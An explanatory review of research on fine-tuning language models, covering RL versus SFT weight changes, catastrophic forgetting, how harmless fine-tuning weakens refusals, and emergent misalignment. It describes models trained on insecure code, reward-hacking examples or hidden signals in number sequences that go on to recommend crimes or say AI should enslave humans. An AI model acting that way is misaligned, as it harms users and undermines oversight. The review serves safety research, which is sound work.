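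The size of an update is also a poor guide to its effect. Altaf added random noise to the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B, making the noise in each weight matrix the same size as the real post-training update to that matrix. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Noise with the same singular values as the real update lowered accuracy just as much. The real update produced a chat model that scores 64.5%. The effect depends on which directions the update changes, and in particular on how those directions relate to the existing weights.

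### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports that RL changes only 5–30% of a model's weights, whereas SFT changes about 85–95%. The weights changed by RL are spread across all the layers. Two RL runs with different random seeds changed sets of weights that overlapped by about 60%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Training only the weights that RL had changed produced almost the same model. The preprint is careless in places (it expands GRPO as "Gated PPO" instead of "Group Relative Policy Optimization"), but Mukherjee and colleagues had already made a similar claim in 2025. If the claim is correct, RL might preserve a model's other abilities because it leaves most of the weights unchanged.

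Some weights may stay unchanged during fine-tuning only because of rounding. Developers often train models in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a step smaller than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical step is much smaller than that. Unless the software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, a weight of 0.02 may never change, no matter how many steps are in the same direction.

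Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating their RL training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. Altaf had the same problem without RL. In a first round of fine-tuning with weights stored in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. In the released OLMo 2 model, 52% of the weights are identical before and after the RL stage, and only 3% of the update's directions are stronger than rounding error alone could produce.

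Rounding could also explain Balashov's other results. The gaps between bf16 numbers are wider for larger weights, so the same large weights would stay unchanged in every run, which would make the sets of changed weights overlap. Freezing weights that would not have changed anyway should make no difference. Balashov found that the weights of the normalisation layers were almost entirely unchanged, and these are often close to 1, where an update has to exceed about 0.002 to change the stored value. None of these papers tested this explanation of the overlap directly, but it fits the results well. RL more likely makes small changes to most weights, and low-precision storage then erases many of those changes.

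### New mechanisms, or new uses for old ones?

The size of an update alone doesn't show whether it taught the model something new or only changed its style. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices, another measure of how many directions they use. Altaf reproduced the measurement, but found that the random update that ruined Qwen3-0.6B changed the effective rank by only 0.5%. A small change in effective rank therefore cannot show that post-training is superficial.

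Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits, the small groups of components that perform a task together. They tried to strengthen circuits deliberately. For each mathematics problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model and located the token at which the incorrect one went wrong. They then searched for components whose output, when doubled, favoured the right token over the wrong one, and trained only those. This raised accuracy by up to 11.4 percentage points and had little effect on three tests of other abilities. In some cases, it changed as little as 1.59% of the components. Strengthening existing components can therefore be enough to improve a skill, though ordinary fine-tuning may work differently.

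The reconstruction test from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* addresses the question for "thinking models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It combines each thinking model with its base model, the pretrained model it came from, in three steps:

1. Sort the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories according to their activations. Examples of such reasoning steps are checking an intermediate result and abandoning a failed approach.
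2. For each category, train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the thinking model would have written.
3. Run both models together. Where they agree on the next token, use it. Where they disagree, use the thinking model's activations to choose a category, add the corresponding vector to the base model's activations, and let the base model write the token.

If the base model solved 40% of problems, the thinking model 80% and this hybrid 70%, the hybrid would have recovered 75% of the gap. For the four thinking models trained with RL, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap on mathematics problems, with steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use forms of reasoning it already has.

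The four distilled models, which were trained on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, don't fit this account. The hybrids recovered only 11% of the gap on average, with essentially no recovery for the two smallest models and about 15–20% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The paper concludes that distillation installs new mechanisms. That is possible, but low recovery shows only that a handful of vectors could not reproduce the difference. A distilled model might combine old mechanisms in ways too complicated for this method to reproduce.

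The 76% also needs some caution because the thinking model runs throughout, and its activations determine when to steer and towards which category. The base model is guided by a better model at exactly the points where the two disagree. So few vectors can't supply whole solutions, but good timing may be a large part of mathematical skill. The result supports the "how" in the paper's title better than it supports the idea that RL teaches little.

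Fine-tuning can add new facts. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 synthetic news articles about fictional changes in the world. Its score on multiple-choice questions about these changes rose from 15% to 41%. The starting model could not have known these facts, so fine-tuning did more than redirect what the model had already learned.

### What models forget

Training a model on a new task can damage its older abilities, because the same weights serve both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained several chat models on one task at a time and tested them on the others, along with a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets. For SFT, they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

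| Task trained on | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Negative losses are slight improvements. SFT also caused more forgetting than RL in a Qwen model of similar size, though that model's losses were smaller. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model also learned less of the new task.

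Padmanabhan and colleagues found that LoRA, which restricts what training can change, usually causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning but also less learning. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the synthetic news, ordinary fine-tuning reached 40.9% on the new facts and lost 14.9 points on a test of following instructions, while LoRA reached 35.6% and lost 4.8 points. But ordinary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate did slightly better than LoRA on both, reaching 36.3% and losing 4.0 points. At least in this case, LoRA's advantage seems to come from gentler training.

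### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used both SFT and RL, with many settings for each, so that they could compare the two methods at the same level of skill on the new task. The RL reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly constant, while the SFT models' scores fell.

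To run many more experiments, the researchers built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. A small network is given an image and must name any even digit if the image shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

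The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned networks, measured on the new task. One curve fitted both SFT and RL and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The best measure of weight change accounted for 58%, and the best measure of activation change for 55%. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%. A developer could use the KL divergence to estimate forgetting without testing the old abilities, which may be too numerous to list.

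The KL divergence between two models depends on whose probabilities weight the logarithms. Shenfeld and colleagues use the starting model's, as in the earlier refusal example that gave 0.23. If the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 0.2, and the fine-tuned one gives 0.96 to "0" and 0.01 to each of the other four, both are always right about even digits, but the divergence is 2.08 nats. If the other four fall to 0.001 each, it rises to 3.92. Weighted by the fine-tuned network's probabilities, it would rise only from 1.39 to 1.58. The divergence Shenfeld and colleagues use is therefore especially large when a model abandons answers it used to give. On the toy task, though, the opposite direction predicted forgetting almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation.

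The researchers attribute RL's advantage to its learning from answers the model already tends to give. Suppose a starting model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the correct answer B with probability 0.4, and another correct answer, C, with probability 0.1. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling leaves B at 0.8 and C at 0.2. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is the closest to the starting model, with a divergence of 0.69 nats weighted by the new probabilities. An SFT dataset in which every answer is C would pull the model to a distribution 2.30 nats away. The researchers call RL's preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor".

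The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the original model. It acknowledges that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof also weights the divergence between the two models by the trained model's probabilities, whereas the divergence that best predicted forgetting was weighted by the original model's. The proof makes the explanation more plausible, but it does not derive the observed relationship between divergence and forgetting.

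The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment with "oracle" labels. For each digit image, the researchers calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, then used them for SFT. This network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as little forgetting as RL itself. So the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm, at least in this toy task. Nobody can calculate such labels for a language model's open-ended answers.

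### Does the explanation hold elsewhere?

Chen and colleagues agree that RL forgets less because it uses on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model in its current state. They tested two other explanations, GRPO's KL penalty and its comparison of each answer with others to the same prompt. Removing the penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm without the comparison, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot about as little. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using an algorithm that trains only on the model's own correct answers. It behaved like GRPO, so RL's resistance to forgetting doesn't depend on learning from mistakes.

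How much a model forgets during SFT can depend on when its training answers were generated. Chen and colleagues had the starting model write answers once, kept the correct ones, and used them for SFT, but this still caused severe forgetting. When they instead had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. The first result doesn't fit easily with RL's Razor, because filtering the starting model's answers is how one obtains the correct solution closest to that model, but the trained models ended up far from it. Repeated training on a fixed sample can apparently move a model well past the distribution the sample came from.

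Chen and colleagues also measured the KL divergence directly, in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. RL had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, as RL's Razor would predict, but the two kinds of SFT didn't follow this pattern. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B learned general knowledge, SFT on its own answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers gave a larger divergence, 9.2, but a smaller loss, 11.9 points. The overall correlation may be weak partly because it combines tasks whose divergences differ enormously in scale. On the arithmetic puzzles, for example, RL had a divergence of 70.6 in a Llama model but caused no forgetting.

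Padmanabhan and colleagues then tested how KL divergence correlates with forgetting in models learning from documents. They compared six fine-tuned versions of each model, none trained with RL, and measured forgetting on two benchmarks. With the synthetic news, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. With a set of biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55. None of these results is statistically significant at the 5% level, because with only six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction. The biomedical training also caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. The study shows that the relationship is not reliably strong in realistic conditions, but it is too small to show that the two are unrelated.

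Together, the experiments provide good support for training a model on its own fresh answers. The evidence that KL divergence determines forgetting comes mostly from the toy task. KL divergence probably distinguishes methods that cause little forgetting from those that cause a lot, but it is much less useful for choosing between two versions of SFT.

Another result from Padmanabhan and colleagues may be more useful for predicting which abilities will suffer. They tested each model on seven benchmarks before its original post-training, after it, and again after fine-tuning on the news articles. Fine-tuning generally did the most damage to the abilities that post-training had improved most, such as following instructions, mathematics and programming. The correlation between the gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Both the gain and the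 loss are calculated from the post-trained score, which inflates the correlation somewhat, but many of the changes are too large for that to be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning can also recover performance lost in post-training. Post-training had reduced Qwen3-8B's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on the unrelated news articles raised it to 53.9%. Fine-tuning seems to return a model part of the way to its pretrained state. If so, other habits acquired in post-training, including refusing harmful requests, are probably fragile too.

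## Why does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and later fine-tuning can undo part of that learning even when its data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for one pass through public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday requests with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. A GPT-4 judge then rated the models' answers to harmful requests:

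| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals generally weakened more with higher learning rates and smaller batches, but not always with more passes through the data. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every dataset. People also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards on purpose, but accidental loss is harder to anticipate because the developer has no reason to suspect the data.

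### Later replications

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, training each on Alpaca and on Dolly with five random seeds. Compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in every case, but the size of the rise depended partly on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, for example, the Llama models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests.

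As a control, the researchers also had the Llama model answer the dataset's questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage, although the LoRA settings and the 4-bit rounding were the same. So the dataset's original answers caused most of the loss, whether through their content or their style. The result fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own answers.

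In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five passes of fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the rate of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples beforehand lowered the Llama model's rate to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples then raised it to 59.6%.

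Fine-tuning also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as comparatively limited, but the model lost almost a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. These training runs were harsh, and a careful developer would probably see less damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in three models that accept audio.

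### How much of the loss comes from the measurement?

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a less consistent effect. They applied LoRA to four Llama and Qwen3 chat models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data, then less common. By the fifth pass, both eight-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as they had before fine-tuning. The final checkpoint usually had the best accuracy on the new task, so developers would most likely use that one. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high or kept rising.

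Some apparent losses of safety were errors by Llama Guard, the model used to judge the replies. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. But this training had taught models to reply with a single letter, and they often did so to unsafe prompts too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

The measured effect also depends on the test prompts. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than its starting model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Across all the prompts, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same problems substantially damaged the same model's safety.

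A modified model may also seem less safe only because the test uses an unfamiliar prompt format. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this explanation on distilled students from three model families. On two benchmarks, the distilled students gave more unsafe answers than the original students, both with and without the usual chat format. The format changed only how much safety declined.

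Measurement problems make small changes in safety hard to trust and probably inflate some large ones. But they are a poor explanation for Fraser and colleagues' results, in which models trained on ordinary written answers became less safe for every random seed used.

### Where refusals might fail

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which make different predictions about what remains in the fine-tuned model.

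One account is that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this idea to later work by Qi and colleagues. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, so training on helpful answers would need to change only the opening to weaken refusals. If this is right, starting the fine-tuned model's answer with the first words of a refusal should restore the rest of the refusal.

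Guo and colleagues tested this by starting the fine-tuned model's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the Llama model with 10,000 examples of extra safety training, this cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version with only 256 such examples, it cut them from 85.7% to 34.9%. The opening clearly has a large effect, but the second model still answered about a third of the requests unsafely.

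Fine-tuning might also weaken refusals by shifting a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing this direction makes chat models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction during fine-tuning in three models and found that it drifted in all of them, fastest early in training and strongly in the layers near the output.

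Drift alone doesn't establish why refusals weaken, and the paper offers the link to safety only as a guess. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) recalculated the direction after fine-tuning on harmful data and found that it still induced refusals, only slightly less effectively. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a separate direction for each category of request that a model should decline. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

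According to the routing account, recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, and fine-tuning disturbs the connection between them. If so, a model whose refusals have weakened should still represent harmful requests as harmful, and a little training should restore its refusals. In the study of audio models, fine-tuning suppressed refusal but the models still detected harm, which fits the first prediction.

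The safe-region account holds that small changes to the weights have little effect on safety, but that safety collapses once the weights have moved far enough. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring how the weights moved towards those of an unsafe reference model. When they trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the weights first moved quickly in that direction, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved similarly, while the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly on Alpaca. The account does not easily explain the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in later passes, because steady movement away from a safe region should make a model less safe.

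These accounts are partly compatible. Weights that leave a safe region could break the routing, and the break would show in the first token.

### Evidence for the routing account

Guo and colleagues looked for the refusal signal inside the fine-tuned Llama model using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into logits as though that layer were the last. In the safety-trained model, words typical of a refusal overtook words typical of compliance in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the logits of the refusal words still rose, but those of the compliance words rose earlier and higher. This supports the idea that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but the signal to comply outweighs it.

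The researchers then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position that determines the first token of the answer. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

That conclusion is too strong, because copying the safe model's final-layer vector would transfer nearly all of its preference wherever the damage had occurred. After that layer, the model only rescales the vector and converts it to logits. The weaker effects at earlier layers are more informative, since they suggest that later computation in the fine-tuned model overrides the copied signal. But the later layers also read activations from the rest of the prompt, and those still came from the fine-tuned model.

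In one matrix of the last layer, the greatest sensitivity to small changes in the weights rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Part of this may be a by-product of the loss, because an answer's probability usually responds more strongly to training when that probability is low.

Refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal, brought unsafe answers back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Much of the model's knowledge of what counts as harmful probably survived, because it would be hard to teach this from scratch with so few examples. It is less clear whether the original connection between that knowledge and refusing survived, since the model might have learned a new one. Giving the same ten examples to a model that had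 never learned to refuse would help settle this.

### Predicting which examples do damage

If some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, a developer could remove them before training. Wang and colleagues score each example in three steps:

1. Calculate how one training step on the example would change each weight matrix.
2. Measure how closely that change points towards an unsafe reference model and towards a safe one, on a scale from −1 to 1.
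3. Subtract the second similarity from the first, and add up the results over all the matrices.

If the change to a matrix had a similarity of 0.30 to the unsafe direction and 0.05 to the safe one, that matrix would add 0.25 to the score. The method compares only the directions of the changes. When the researchers also included the size of the changes, examples with short answers got high scores whether or not they did much damage.

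To test the scores, they divided Dolly examples into five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to least risky, and trained a separate model on each. These are the resulting rates of unsafe answers:

| Training group | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 71.3% | 79.8% |
| Second | 29.5% | 57.3% |
| Third | 10.2% | 37.5% |
| Fourth | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Lowest scores | 2.6% | 4.7% |

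Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the unsafe reference, the rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 tests. With five other scoring methods, this happened in only 2 of 30. The advantage is smaller when separating only the highest and lowest groups, where the average gap was 49.9 percentage points, compared with 43.8 for a reward model that rated how safe each example looked.

Scores from one model also ranked the groups correctly for another, but even the least risky group could do considerable harm. Llama-3.1 still gave unsafe answers to 28% of the requests after training on the group that was least risky according to Qwen3's scores.

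Selecting data may also help less when training is aggressive. Guo and colleagues used an older method to choose the 100 Alpaca examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety. After full fine-tuning on these examples, the model gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples.

### Defences and what they cost

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) filters fine-tuning data by removing examples that would make the model less likely to refuse, which it judges from the logits of "I" and "Sure" at the start of an answer. The researchers mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 examples that looked innocuous but were known to weaken refusals. After fine-tuning on the unfiltered mixture, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers 75% of the time. Filtering with GradShield reduced this to 1%, compared with 53% for Llama Guard, and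 performance on the summaries hardly changed. Because the researchers deliberately included damaging examples, the result is weaker evidence about datasets like Alpaca, in which the risk is spread across more examples.

Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring the examples adds 25% to the computation for a four-pass fine-tune. But their method first trains on all the data, and scores the examples only if the resulting model fails a safety test. If it fails, the method then trains again, which more than doubles the total computation.

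**Constraining the update.** In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the Llama model gave unsafe answers 75.4% of the time after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, but 2.4% of the time when they used LoRA instead, and its MMLU score barely fell. With 5,000 examples, the rate under LoRA rose to 44.8%.

SafeLoRA treats the difference between a pretrained model's weights and its chat version's as a guide to safety, and adjusts LoRA updates that diverge too far from it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate checkpoints with and without this adjustment. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.2% with the adjustment, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On science questions, the same model's accuracy fell by 4.1 points, and its harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7%.

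Other methods protect the refusal direction itself. Mathematics training with RefusalGuard reportedly left models much safer than ordinary LoRA did, with competitive accuracy. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds the starting model's refusal direction back into the weights after fine-tuning. In a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data, this cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. The model already refused plainly harmful requests, so the benefit was against adversarial prompts.

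Qi and colleagues added safety examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples and to 19.7% with 500. Using 1,000 gave 22.1%, so going beyond 500 didn't help, and the rate stayed well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues used 10 to 50 examples to repair models after fine-tuning. Their method looks far more effective, though they used different models and tests. It mostly preserved scores on general benchmarks, but in one case a reading test score fell by 10.6 points. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a repaired model has also started refusing harmless requests, so developers using this method would need to test for that separately.

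## Why can training on one narrow task change behaviour everywhere?

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow task starts giving harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to that task. A model with weakened refusals, by contrast, gives harmful answers only when someone makes a harmful request.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for coding help, and the answer is code with an undisclosed security vulnerability. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

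The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The same training produced misaligned answers about 50% of the time in the newer GPT-4.1 and almost never in weaker models. The researchers had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers, so these results make the effect look more common than it is. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o was 6%.

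Several control models help to show what matters in the data. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Emergent misalignment is also a different failure from the loss of refusals. Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied with them but did not show the same misalignment on ordinary questions, while the insecure-code models generally kept refusing explicit harmful requests.

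Training on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere even in a model without chat training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that had only been pretrained. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a small web application. Versions trained on insecure code gave many more misaligned answers than versions trained on secure code. The exact rates mean little, because the same answer can be both insecure code and misaligned, such as a script that opens a pop-up saying "join my cult".

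### Other data that have the same effect

Training on bad advice can also misalign a model. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 40% with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task to get a high score, can have the same effect even when the tasks themselves are harmless. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed misalignment from reward hacking in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning.

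Training on number sequences alone can also make a model misaligned. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model instructed to be evil continued sequences of numbers, and its answers often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on these sequences, without the instruction, made it misaligned, most strongly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Removing the numbers with bad associations may not prevent this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers became misaligned even after such numbers were removed.

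Even harmless data can have some effect. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. Of the model's coherent answers to the eight questions, 5.88% were misaligned. The rate was 4.52% after training on 200 correct, harmless answers with a scatological theme, such as facts about manure. Other researchers had reported 4.01% after training on misaligned code. The fine-tuning also did some general damage, since the judge rated only 918 of the 1,200 answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes as coherent.

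In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found something similar with text written by people. They trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Harmful content alone therefore can't explain the whole effect.

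### A persona that was already in the model

During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including reckless and malicious ones. According to the persona account, narrow fine-tuning makes one of these characters more prominent, and the change spreads to other topics because the model uses the same internal representation of character everywhere. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a version of this account in 2025, after finding features in a model's activations that correspond to personas. The same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed monitoring and controlling character traits with "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to those traits.

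The most direct test comes from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. He looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. Have the model write an answer under a neutral system prompt.
2. Feed the identical answer through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious.
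3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The words are the same, so the difference reflects who the model has been told is speaking.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and keep the four directions that best describe the differences.

Nadaf did this separately for four domains, including medicine and code. The four resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. He then intervened on the shared subspace in three ways and measured the share of misaligned answers:

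| Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the subspace to the activations of the untouched model | 0.0% | up to 45.4% |

Removing a random subspace of the same rank from the activations left the rate at 27.5%, and adding a random vector of the same size to the untouched model caused no misalignment, so the persona subspace clearly matters more than an arbitrary one. The second intervention acted on the gradient, the set of adjustments that training makes to the weights, and stopped the trained matrices from changing their output along the persona directions. It had no effect, possibly because the existing weights can already produce output along those directions and training only has to change how strongly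 they do so.

The first result is less impressive because the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its rate of giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 90% to zero. This is partly a matter of definition, since Nadaf measured both kinds of bad answer on the same alignment scale. But the intervention may simply have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice, leaving nothing to spread. The third result is somewhat expected, because the directions came from prompts about a dangerously reckless speaker. And when Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. The subspace seems important for learning the behaviour, but a trained model may also produce that behaviour in other ways. All of these results come from one model of moderate size.

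In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on the same questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with answers that were either merely incorrect or written in an "evil" character. The evil answers caused much more misalignment and hardly changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the incorrect answers lowered them. Models can therefore acquire a bad character without losing much ability. The experiment is weaker evidence about training on insecure code, because the evil answers already displayed the malice that the researchers then measured.

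### What the data imply about their author

Betley and colleagues proposed that the change in behaviour depends on the assistant's apparent intent. Someone who secretly gives a user vulnerable code is probably malicious, while someone who provides it for a security class is not. This fits well with the persona account, in which the intent implied by the data would determine which character the model adopts.

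The main evidence is the control in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, but later experiments suggest that training on this data can also cause misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions included wording about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training prompts. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

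In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, intent made little difference. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. The insecure code increased this preference slightly more than the same code with an educational request, and the difference was about 7% of the effect they had in common. Ordinary chat data increased it more than either. After training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite order from the original experiment. Larger models may be better at inferring intent, which would explain the difference from GPT-4o, but these experiments don't test that.

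### Erosion of earlier training

Fine-tuning can undo part of post-training, so emergent misalignment might be what remains when good behaviour is lost. This would explain why harmless data about manure or architecture have an effect. It would also explain why models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (r = −0.60) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). However, a model with a high initial score has more room to decline, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

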